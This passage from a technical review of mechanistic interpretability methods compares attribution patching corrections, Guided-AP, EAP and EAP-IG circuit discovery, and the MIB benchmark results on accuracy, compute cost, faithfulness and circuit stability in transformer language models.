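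This rate assumes that the metric has continuous second derivatives everywhere between a and a′, and that the Hessian changes by at most a finite constant L times the distance moved. The remainder is then at most L × |d|³ / 6 after one correction and at most L × |d|³ / (6K²) after K sub-steps. For a³, the second derivative is 6a, so L is 6 and the bounds for one and two sub-steps are 8 and 2, which match the actual errors.

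The toy network violates the assumption because a ReLU has a kink. With h2 fixed at 1, the output is ReLU(h1 − 1), which has a slope of 1 at h1 = 2 and a second derivative of 0. One correction therefore changes nothing, and the estimate for h1 stays at 2 instead of the exact 1. With two sub-steps:

- The first goes from h1 = 2 to h1 = 1. The slope at its start is 1, so it contributes 1.
- The second starts at the kink. If we take the slope there as 0, it contributes 0.

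The total of 1 is exact, but only because a sub-step happens to start at the kink. Five sub-steps give 1.2.

A single correction can also fail on a smooth function. For the saturated attention weight that fell from 0.9997 to 0.0003, the first-order estimate of the fall was 0.005. One correction raises the estimate to 0.05, and five sub-steps raise it to 0.95, close to the true 0.999.

Zhang and Wang tested their assumption by computing Hessian-vector products at three points along each path and estimating L from the differences. The bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The failures in GPT-2 were concentrated in the first layer. Three points along one direction can only underestimate L, so the bound is a useful rule of thumb but gives no guarantee for a particular head.

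### Does the error arise downstream?

To show that later layers cause the error, Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole network with that of a neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature alone produced errors above 750%.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. If z is the sum that enters f, the chain rule gives the full second derivative as

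f″(z) × (gradient of M with respect to f) + f′(z)² × (second derivative of M with respect to f).

The paper's local correction uses f″(z) but omits the gradient that should multiply it. That gradient converts a change in the neuron's output into a change in the metric, and it varies from neuron to neuron, so the correction should do badly even if the neuron's own nonlinearity caused all the error.

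Other results in the paper suggest that the local nonlinearity matters a great deal for neurons. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% for neurons scored before their activation function and 4.3% for neurons scored after it. The second-order correction reduced the 35.2% error to 11.7%, so it was less effective than scoring neurons after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues did. An attention head's output doesn't pass through an activation function of its own, so the errors for heads must arise in later layers.

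### Errors for attention heads

The main experiments compare the estimated and exact effects of attention head outputs on the log probability of the correct next token. Zhang and Wang averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for the five heads with the largest exact effects, then divided by the range of the exact effects. The table gives this error as a percentage. For IOI, the contrast prompt swaps the names, and for factual prompts it replaces one token with a random one.

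| Model and task | First-order | One correction | Five sub-steps | Integrated gradients, one head at a time | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – | 30.56 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – | 71.35 |

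On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, one correction more than halved the error and five sub-steps removed 82% of it. In Pythia-410M, one correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the change in activation was too large for a single quadratic step, which overshot. Five sub-steps brought the error down to slightly less than it was with no correction.

For the integrated-gradients column, Zhang and Wang move a single head's output from its clean to its contrast value, hold the rest of the clean run fixed, and average the gradient along the way. Conductance instead moves the whole input along a path. For h1 in the toy network, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so the integrated-gradients score is ½ × 2 = 1, the exact effect of replacing h1. Its conductance was 2 because h2 moved along with it. As the number of points on the path grows, the integrated-gradients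 score always converges to the activation patching result.

That makes the remaining errors puzzling. The integral used ten points, and with 35 points the error on Pythia-410M was 18.47%, no better than before. If the estimates and the exact scores described the same intervention, more points should have brought the error towards 0. An error that stays around 18%, or 40% on factual prompts, suggests a mismatch between the two or a numerical problem, neither of which can be fixed by correcting for curvature. This error doesn't affect the corrections' success on IOI in GPT-2 and Llama, but the factual results are hard to interpret until someone explains it.

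### The reliability score

The size of the correction can also serve as a warning. The reliability score is

|½ × dᵀHd| ÷ |first-order estimate|.

A score of 0.1 means that the correction would change the estimate by 10%, and a score above 1 means that it could reverse the sign. (Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate.)

For example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small helps detect the repeated name in IOI. It has the seventh-largest exact effect, 0.765, but its first-order estimate is 0.174, which ranks it 27th. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score is (0.404 − 0.174) / 0.174 = 1.32, above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang use to flag a unit.

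In a test of the score on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, an estimate counted as unreliable if its relative error exceeded 50%. At the threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of all estimates. It caught 89% of the unreliable ones (recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were unreliable (precision). For every 1,000 units, it would flag 400, including about 256 false alarms, and miss about 18 unreliable estimates. False alarms only waste compute, so the low precision is tolerable if checking a unit takes little time.

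The reliability score misses the same errors as the correction. For h1 in the toy network, the second derivative is 0, so the score is 0, the best possible value, even though the estimate is twice the true effect.

### The cost for a whole model

Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head per prompt for one correction, and ten for five sub-steps. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so the totals are much larger.

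| Method | Passes for one head | Passes for 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 1 forward | 1,024 forward |
| One correction | 2 backward | 2,048 backward |
| Five sub-steps | 10 backward | 10,240 backward |
| Integrated gradients with ten points, one head at a time | 10 backward | 10,240 backward |

The heads can share the first backward pass, which would bring the total for one correction down to 1,025. But a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so exact activation patching is still faster. It also leaves no error, so by this count correcting the estimates one head at a time is pointless.

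Zhang and Wang describe integrated gradients as infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B, at about 25 GPU-days per task, although five sub-steps need the same number of passes. They say the software can instead correct all heads together in two backward passes. It would join the changes of all heads into one long vector d, compute Hd once, and read off each head's part.

That shortcut computes a different quantity, because head i's part of Hd contains both its own curvature and its interactions with every other head. For example, suppose the metric is a × b and both units fall from 1 to 0. Replacing a alone lowers the metric by 1, and the first-order estimate for a is also 1, so it needs no correction. The correction from the joint vector reduces that estimate to ½. The two corrected scores add up to 1, the effect of replacing both units, so they are reasonable shares of the joint effect but wrong as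 predictions of single replacements.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the combined size of a head's interactions in Qwen3-8B on IOI was a median of 5.8 times its own curvature among 32 heads, and 77.2 times among all 1,152. A correction for all heads at once would therefore consist mostly of interactions. Unless those interactions happen to cancel, the accuracy figures for single heads and the claim of two passes per prompt can't describe the same computation.

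### Comparisons with GIM, AtP* and RelP

In the main comparison, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Zhang and Wang do not count this against GIM, because it is meant for circuits, not single heads. GIM halves gradients and flattens attention weights, and both changes deliberately move its estimates away from the effect of a single replacement.

They left AtP* and RelP out of that comparison because these methods score units of a different size. A smaller test on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M included AtP*. The error for attention heads was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP*, 2.6% for GIM and 1.0% for the second-order correction. GIM beat plain attribution patching in this test, which was not limited to the five most important heads. The AtP* result comes from a reimplementation whose description of GradDrop differs from the original method.

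It remains open whether a modified backward pass such as RelP could do as well as the second-order correction for the heads with the largest effects. Zhang and Wang did not compare the two on the same prompts with the same error measure. The comparison matters in practice because RelP needs far less compute than a separate correction for each head. The experiments also scored only the outputs of heads, so they did not cover queries and keys, which the QK fix in AtP* is designed for.

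### Guided-AP

Guided-AP uses exact patching both to replace estimates and to learn how wrong the others are. On a single prompt, Zhang and colleagues run it separately for each layer, with 256 exact measurements:

1. Compute the first-order estimate for every neuron.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight random neurons from each group. These 64 neurons are the pilot.
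3. Subtract each pilot neuron's estimate from its exact effect, and take the median of the differences.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest estimates outside the pilot.
5. Add the median difference to the estimate of every neuron not yet patched.

Suppose a layer has five units and we can make only two measurements. We compare patching A and B, the units with the largest and second-largest estimates, with patching A and using D as a pilot.

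| Unit | First-order estimate | Exact effect | Difference | After patching A and B | Guided-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 3.6 | −1.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total absolute error | 2.2 | | | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With only one pilot unit, the median difference is that unit's difference, −0.2. Adding this to the estimates for B, C and E makes B's estimate exact, reduces C's error, and reverses the sign of E's error without changing its size.

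The pilot has to be representative. If we instead shifted C, D and E by the median difference from A and B, which is −0.8, the total error would be 1.8. When Zhang and colleagues shifted by the median from the highest-ranked measurements on Gemma-2-9B, the error nearly doubled on IOI and on subject–verb agreement, and fell by just 3% on factual prompts.

A shared shift helps only if most errors have the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of a layer's errors had the same sign in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task. The shift must also remove more error than the pilot adds by taking measurements away from neurons with larger estimates.

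### Results on single prompts

Zhang and colleagues scored all MLP neurons in three layers each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The baseline uses the same running time as Guided-AP to patch the neurons with the largest estimates, and leaves the other estimates unchanged. The table shows how much lower Guided-AP's mean absolute error was.

| Model | IOI | Factual prompts | Subject–verb agreement |
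|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The gain on Qwen3-32B is notable because 256 measurements cover only 1% of a layer's 25,600 neurons, though the IOI figure for that model is based on ten prompts. Part of the shared error may be numerical rounding. When the researchers recomputed the final readout at higher precision, the reductions for Gemma-2-9B fell to between 10% and 23%.

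They also compared Guided-AP with other corrections on 30 IOI prompts for Gemma-2-9B. The error here is the total absolute error divided by the total absolute effect. All methods except those in the first and last rows correct or patch only part of the layer.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
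| AtP*, then patching the largest estimates | 1.286% | 3.46 |
| One second-order correction for 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five sub-steps for 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients with eight points for 256 neurons, one at a time | 1.313% | 147.10 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Activation patching for all 14,336 neurons | 0 | 125.24 |

The timings are consistent with the pass counts. Running five sub-steps for 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly, and even a single correction took about eight times as long per neuron as an exact measurement.

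The errors are small for every method. Even near-perfect scores for the 256 highest-ranked neurons barely reduce the total error, because most of it comes from thousands of neurons with small effects. Only Guided-AP's shift adjusts the scores of those neurons, which makes it useful for getting accurate values across a whole layer. It adds little for someone who wants a short list, since both Guided-AP and the baseline found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

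The time saved also depends on the accuracy required. On IOI, Guided-AP took 2.08 seconds per layer to bring the average error on Gemma-2-9B below 1%, while patching in order of the estimates took 16.37 seconds. For subject–verb agreement, 32 exact measurements were enough and took a third of Guided-AP's time. For factual prompts, Guided-AP did not bring the error below 1%.

### Learning errors over many prompts

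A unit's error often recurs from one prompt to the next, so measurements on some prompts can correct the estimates on others. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts and then scored the heads on 100 new prompts.

The best results were for a head's average effect over many prompts. Guided-AP adds the head's mean measured error to the attribution patching estimate of that average, and needs no exact measurements on the new prompts. On factual prompts, this lowered the error by 75% to 79% in the two models. Using the mean of the measured effects as the estimate, instead of making this correction, produced 6 to 15 times more error.

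On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same correction raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they measured the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt. Suppose a head's exact effect is 2 below a large estimate on one prompt and 0.4 above small estimates on three others. On average, the exact effect is 0.2 below the estimate. If the researchers measure the head only on the first prompt, they subtract 2 from its average estimate, and the error grows from 0.2 to 1.8.

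A variant of the method that uses random curvature probes supports this explanation. The probes cover every head on every calibration prompt, and the variant lowered the average error in the case where Guided-AP raised it. But the probes also measure something different from exact effects, and that difference could explain the improvement. Repeating the exact measurements on randomly chosen heads would be a better test.

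The measurements can also be used to learn which heads to patch on later prompts, but this worked less reliably. With 16 exact measurements per prompt and a projected total of 10,000 prompts, learned selection lowered the error on IOI in Qwen3-8B by 12% compared with patching the heads with the largest estimates using the same total compute. On factual prompts, it raised the error by 20% in the same model and by 18% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

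Both uses require initial measurements, so they save computation overall only in long analyses. Where correcting averages helped, the savings would offset the computation used for those measurements after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Learned selection, including the version with curvature probes, would need between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts to reach that point at the smallest budget. These figures are projected from the computation measured on 100 prompts. For an analysis of only 100 prompts, patching the largest estimates was better in every setting.

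## Comparing methods on circuit benchmarks

Corrections to attribution patching give better scores for single units, but even exact scores can select units that fail to work together. A circuit therefore needs a test of its own. Researchers keep the circuit, replace everything outside it with values from the contrast prompt, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. With m for the metric,

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

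where m(nothing) is the metric when every unit has its contrast value. A circuit that recovers none of the behaviour scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1.

Suppose three units A, B and C all have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, and the metric is min(A + B, 1) + 0.1 × C. The full model's metric on the clean prompt is 1.1. Replacing only A or only B doesn't change it, because the other unit keeps min(A + B, 1) at 1. The exact scores of A and B are therefore 0, while C's is 0.1.

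| Units kept | Metric | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| A | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| A and C | 1.1 | 1 |

Using these exact scores to choose a one-unit circuit would select C, the worst choice. Restoring clean values one at a time in the contrast run would give A and B a score of 1 each and rank them correctly. But restoration fails in the opposite case, where the output needs both A and B, because restoring either one alone has no effect.

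### From units to connections

Most circuit methods score the connections between units, called edges. Every attention head and MLP layer reads from the residual stream, so an edge runs from every unit to every later one. Replacing an edge changes what one later unit receives from an earlier one, while all other later units still receive the original output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Of these, 31,320 lead into attention heads (counting query, key and value inputs separately), 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the logits.

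ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests edges one at a time. It replaces an edge's value with its contrast value and deletes the edge if the metric changes by less than a threshold. Each test runs on the graph left by earlier deletions, which helps with redundancy. In the example, ACDC would delete A's edge and then keep B's, because nothing else would still carry the signal. Whether A or B survives depends on the order of the tests.

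ACDC needs about one forward pass per edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, say that this number grows exponentially with the number of units, but the number of edges grows only with roughly its square. That is still too many passes for a large model, so they replaced the search with edge attribution patching (EAP). The score of an edge from unit u to unit v is

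(output of u on the clean prompt − output of u on the contrast prompt) · gradient of the metric with respect to the input of v.

This is the first-order estimate with the gradient taken at v's input. It takes the same three passes as attribution patching, plus one dot product per edge. The circuit consists of the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the method Hanna and colleagues introduced, replaces the single gradient with an average. It mixes the token embeddings of the two prompts in m proportions, runs the model on each mixture, and averages the gradients at the input of v:

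(output of u on the clean prompt − output of u on the contrast prompt) · (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ gradient at mixture k,

where mixture k is the contrast embeddings plus k/m of the difference between the clean and contrast embeddings. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. Because the whole input moves, the same five gradients serve every edge. A slower variant, EAP-IG-activations, moves the activations themselves and has to do so for each layer separately.

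Moving everything together also helps with redundant units. In the example, A and B rise together from 0 to 1, and the metric responds to each of them until they reach 0.5. The average gradient is 0.5, so A and B score 0.5 each (0.4 with five points) and outrank C. A score of 0.5 wrongly predicts the effect of replacing either unit alone, which is 0, but it selects a better circuit than the exact value does.

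| Method | Passes for one prompt pair in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge | About 32,500 forward |
| ACDC | Up to about 32,500 forward, in sequence |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | About 6 forward, 5 backward |
| EAP-IG-activations, 5 steps | About 60 forward, 60 backward |

EAP also restricts the choice of metric. The KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones, is at its minimum on the clean run. Its gradient there is therefore 0, so every EAP score would be 0. EAP-IG avoids this because most of its gradients come from mixtures.

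### Overlap with hand-made circuits

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out circuits by hand: indirect object identification (IOI), completing Python documentation, and "greater-than", in which the model must finish "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. They measured how well each method separated edges inside the hand-made circuit from edges outside it. EAP did better than ACDC on two of the three tasks. On the documentation task, running ACDC on the edges EAP kept worked better than EAP alone.

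EAP achieved this even though its scores estimated the exact effects poorly, explaining only 27% of their variance on the documentation task. Syed and colleagues take the fitted slope of 0.53 to mean that EAP overestimates effects by a factor of two, but noise in the estimates would also flatten the slope.

Overlap with a hand-made circuit is a weak test. It works only for tasks that somebody has already analysed, and Syed and colleagues concede that the hand-made circuits are imperfect. It also treats all parts as equally important, but if a signal has to pass through ten units in a row, a circuit that omits any one of them loses the signal. Hanna and colleagues conclude that high overlap does not always imply faithfulness.

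Hanna and colleagues compared methods by faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task and more faithful on many. Circuits based on exact patching were more faithful than both on some tasks, so approximating patching can reduce faithfulness. The researchers were looking for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's behaviour with 1–2% of the edges. They built each circuit with a greedy search because taking the top-scoring edges gave less faithful circuits.

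### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, turned this kind of comparison into a public benchmark with fixed prompts, fixed contrast prompts and a hidden test set. It has four tasks:

- IOI
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions whose answer stands in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?"
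- ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school tests, split into an easy and a challenging part

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The comparison includes a task only for models that can do it reasonably well, which leaves 11 combinations of model and task.

Earlier papers had used faithfulness both to find parts that improve performance and to reproduce the model's behaviour, including its weaknesses. The benchmark scores these two goals separately. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and the evaluation plots faithfulness against size. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best.

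In the toy network, keeping h1 and replacing h2 gives an output of 2 instead of 1, a faithfulness of 2. This raises the circuit's CPR, but CMD counts it as an error of 1. For the same reason, Mueller and colleagues rank edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. A high CPR is therefore not evidence of a good explanation. The best CPR on IOI in Gemma-2 is 3.20, which means that across all sizes the circuits preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the full model does.

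Both areas depend mostly on large circuits, because circuits with 10% to 100% of the edges take up 90% of the horizontal axis. A method that finds a perfect circuit with 1% of the edges would have a CMD only about 0.04 better than one that needs 5%. Random circuits in GPT-2 have a CMD of 0.75, the same as a method would get if its circuits recovered nothing at any size up to half the model.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small transformer, with six layers of four heads each, to solve IOI through a circuit they had specified in advance, so the correct circuit is known. For this model, they report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge inside the circuit outranks one outside it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

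### Results by method and by type of unit

The table shows some of the results. The first column of numbers is the AUROC for the known circuit, where higher is better, and the rest are CMD scores, where lower is better. Dashes mark combinations that took too much time or memory.

| Method | Known circuit | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 |
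|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
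| Attribution patching, neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Li and Janson's learned mask trains a probability of keeping each edge, with a penalty for keeping too many. Information flow routes involve no intervention and score an edge by how similar the earlier unit's output is to the later unit's input.

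Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is the best method on average over both measures. Its advantage over plain EAP comes mainly from CPR, where it scored 1.63 against 0.26 on IOI in Qwen-2.5 and 2.08 against 0.85 in Llama-3.1. On CMD, the two are often equal. On the model with the known circuit, plain EAP did slightly better.

Exact patching did far worse than EAP-IG on Qwen-2.5, although EAP was designed to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They could run exact patching on only a smaller set of prompts, and the effects of replacing components one at a time may poorly predict the effect of replacing them together, as with the redundant units above. The smaller sample probably doesn't explain the AUROC of 0.28, since noise would move the score towards 0.5, not below it.

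The "neurons" in this benchmark are single dimensions of the vectors that heads and MLP layers write to the residual stream, unlike the MLP neurons of earlier sections. They did badly on CMD throughout. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to the way the benchmark measures circuit size. Including a neuron adds its share of all the outgoing edges, even if only one of them matters, so neuron circuits cannot be as small as edge circuits. Neurons sometimes did well on CPR. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, neurons chosen with integrated gradients scored 1.87, while EAP-IG's edges scored 1.05.

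MLP neurons can do much better when circuit size is counted differently. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how ESM-3, a protein sequence model, fills in a hidden amino acid in a segment that occurs twice. They first used integrated gradients to find a circuit of attention heads and MLP layers, then kept only the highest-scoring neurons in each of its MLP layers. Keeping about 3% of the neurons per layer recovered most of the circuit's performance. However, they kept all the circuit's attention heads, so the result shows that few MLP neurons are needed alongside those heads, not that 3% of the model is enough.

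### The 2025 shared task

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop held a competition on the benchmark, and three teams entered eight circuit methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

Philipp Mondorf and colleagues combined methods in three ways. They averaged the scores from EAP and both forms of EAP-IG. Separately, they used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, which learns a mask. Their hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

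Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how edges are chosen from them. They recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores had inconsistent signs. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute score. Finally, they replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which optimises the whole selection at once.

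*Whole paths.* Brunello and colleagues scored complete routes from the input to the logits, instead of single edges.

Arad and colleagues report the entries' scores on the hidden test set alongside baseline scores that match MIB's scores on the public test set. The table below covers IOI and uses MIB's hidden-set scores for the two baselines, so that all rows are comparable.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
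|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.89 | 1.73 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.01 | 0.48 | 2.39 | 1.20 |
| Average of three methods | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| Hybrid of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Better selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Averaging clearly raised CPR, while CMD had little room to improve. Mondorf and colleagues submitted results only for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, so we don't know whether their gains carry over to larger models. The selection method ran on more models and raised CPR on IOI in Llama-3.1 from 2.04 to 2.39. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.45, worse than ordinary EAP-IG's 0.14. This result and the path method's failure on Qwen-2.5 contradict Arad and colleagues' statement that all entries matched or beat the strongest baselines. GIM's high average scores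 also come from this benchmark.

### Do the same circuits come back?

A faithful circuit could still depend on the particular prompts used to find it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat the circuit as a statistical estimate and measure how much it varies using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. They tested IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B.

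Some of the variation in scores across prompts comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's *exact* score across prompts was typically about half the mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise.

Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise. If an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, an average over 1,000 prompts is accurate to about 3%. Selecting edges then brings back some of the instability, because small changes in the averages can alter which edges are selected when those near the cut-off have nearly equal averages. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the procedure with EAP-IG, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Two circuits of 100 edges each would have that index if they shared about 72 edges. The overlap was lower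 in Llama than in GPT-2. The paper proposes an index above 0.8 as a provisional standard, which would require two such circuits to share at least 89 edges.

Changing the method had larger effects. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one circuit had a Jaccard index of only 0.07 with the median circuit from seven configurations. But these circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, and an index of 0.07 means that a circuit of nine edges and a circuit of six share one edge. The circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. The experiment shows that tiny, unfaithful circuits are unstable, which is less worrying than instability in faithful ones.

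Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to EAP-IG's formula. It multiplies the average gradient by the *total* change in an activation, as if the activation moved at a constant speed. Their method, CEAP, scores edges by conductance, which uses the change over each step instead. Suppose x goes from 0 to 1 and two branches add to the output:

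| Branch | True change in output | EAP-IG score | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ = x², contributing y₁² | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| y₂ = x, contributing 0.8 × y₂ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

EAP-IG ranks the less important branch first. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always orders such additive branches correctly. Using edges also removes the problem the residual stream caused for conductance in transformers. If we cut the graph between two layers and include the edges that skip past them, every path crosses the cut once, so the conductances of the cut edges add up to the total change in the metric.

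They compared the two methods on four models (GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models), drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and often more, which makes its results more repeatable, but the two methods had similar faithfulness and used about the same amount of computation.

Wu and colleagues kept the prompt templates separate because different wordings of the same task produced different circuits. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. A circuit averaged over both groups would then describe neither. Méloux and colleagues report the opposite pattern, with an average Jaccard index of 0.80 under paraphrasing, higher than under resampling. But they did not paraphrase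 the subject–verb prompts, where Wu and colleagues show the split most clearly, so the paraphrasing and resampling averages do not cover the same tasks.

Faithfulness can also vary wildly between individual prompts, which Wu and colleagues consider mostly harmless. The formula divides by the model's own change in the metric. If the circuit overshoots that change by 0.05, faithfulness is 1.05 when the change is 1, but 6 when the change is 0.01.

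Pomerants and colleagues dealt with instability by repeating the search on different samples and interpreting only the parts it found consistently. In ESM-3, this left 149 of 1,152 attention heads and 1.7% of the MLP neurons.

### Is a circuit specific to its task?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* adds two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that most of the same units matter on different prompts for the same task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than others. The study covers six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, it selects the top 10% of units by EAP-IG score, then defines the task's circuit as the units selected for at least half the prompts. It runs the experiment once with heads and whole MLP layers as units and once with single MLP neurons. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's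 accuracy from zero-ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

| | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of one prompt's units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and layers are therefore consistent, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own, mainly because the circuits share MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP layers and three heads, one of which attended mainly to the beginning-of-text token. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions as zero ablation.

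Removing the units found in only one of two circuits did not isolate that circuit's task either, except for addition. Removing the addition-only units reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

The neuron circuits are specific but differ greatly from prompt to prompt. Ablating their consensus still harms most tasks more than ablating random neurons does. IOI, a task the field relies on heavily, is an exception, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Learned features behaved much like neurons in the one model tested.

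The circuits also depended more on the method than on the task. For heads and layers, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Both methods may have found parts that matter, but a list of parts from either one cannot be treated as the only circuit for a task.

It can be reasonable for circuits to share units. Pomerants and colleagues expected overlap because all three of their tasks involved repeated protein segments: random sequences with exact repeats, natural proteins with exact repeats, and natural proteins whose repeats had mutated. They tested each circuit on the other tasks. The circuit for mutated repeats was faithful on all three, while the other two could not fully handle mutated repeats. Testing a circuit on another task shows whether it can perform that task, which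 counting shared units does not.

### Settings that change the question

All these comparisons take activation patching as their reference, and the result of activation patching depends on its settings.

Mueller and colleagues supply eight contrast prompts for each IOI sentence. One reverses the right answer by changing which name occurs twice, and another makes a third name the giver, which leaves no right answer. They warn that if the contrast prompt swaps in a random name, the circuit explains why the model prefers the right name to a random one, not how it chooses between the two names in the sentence.

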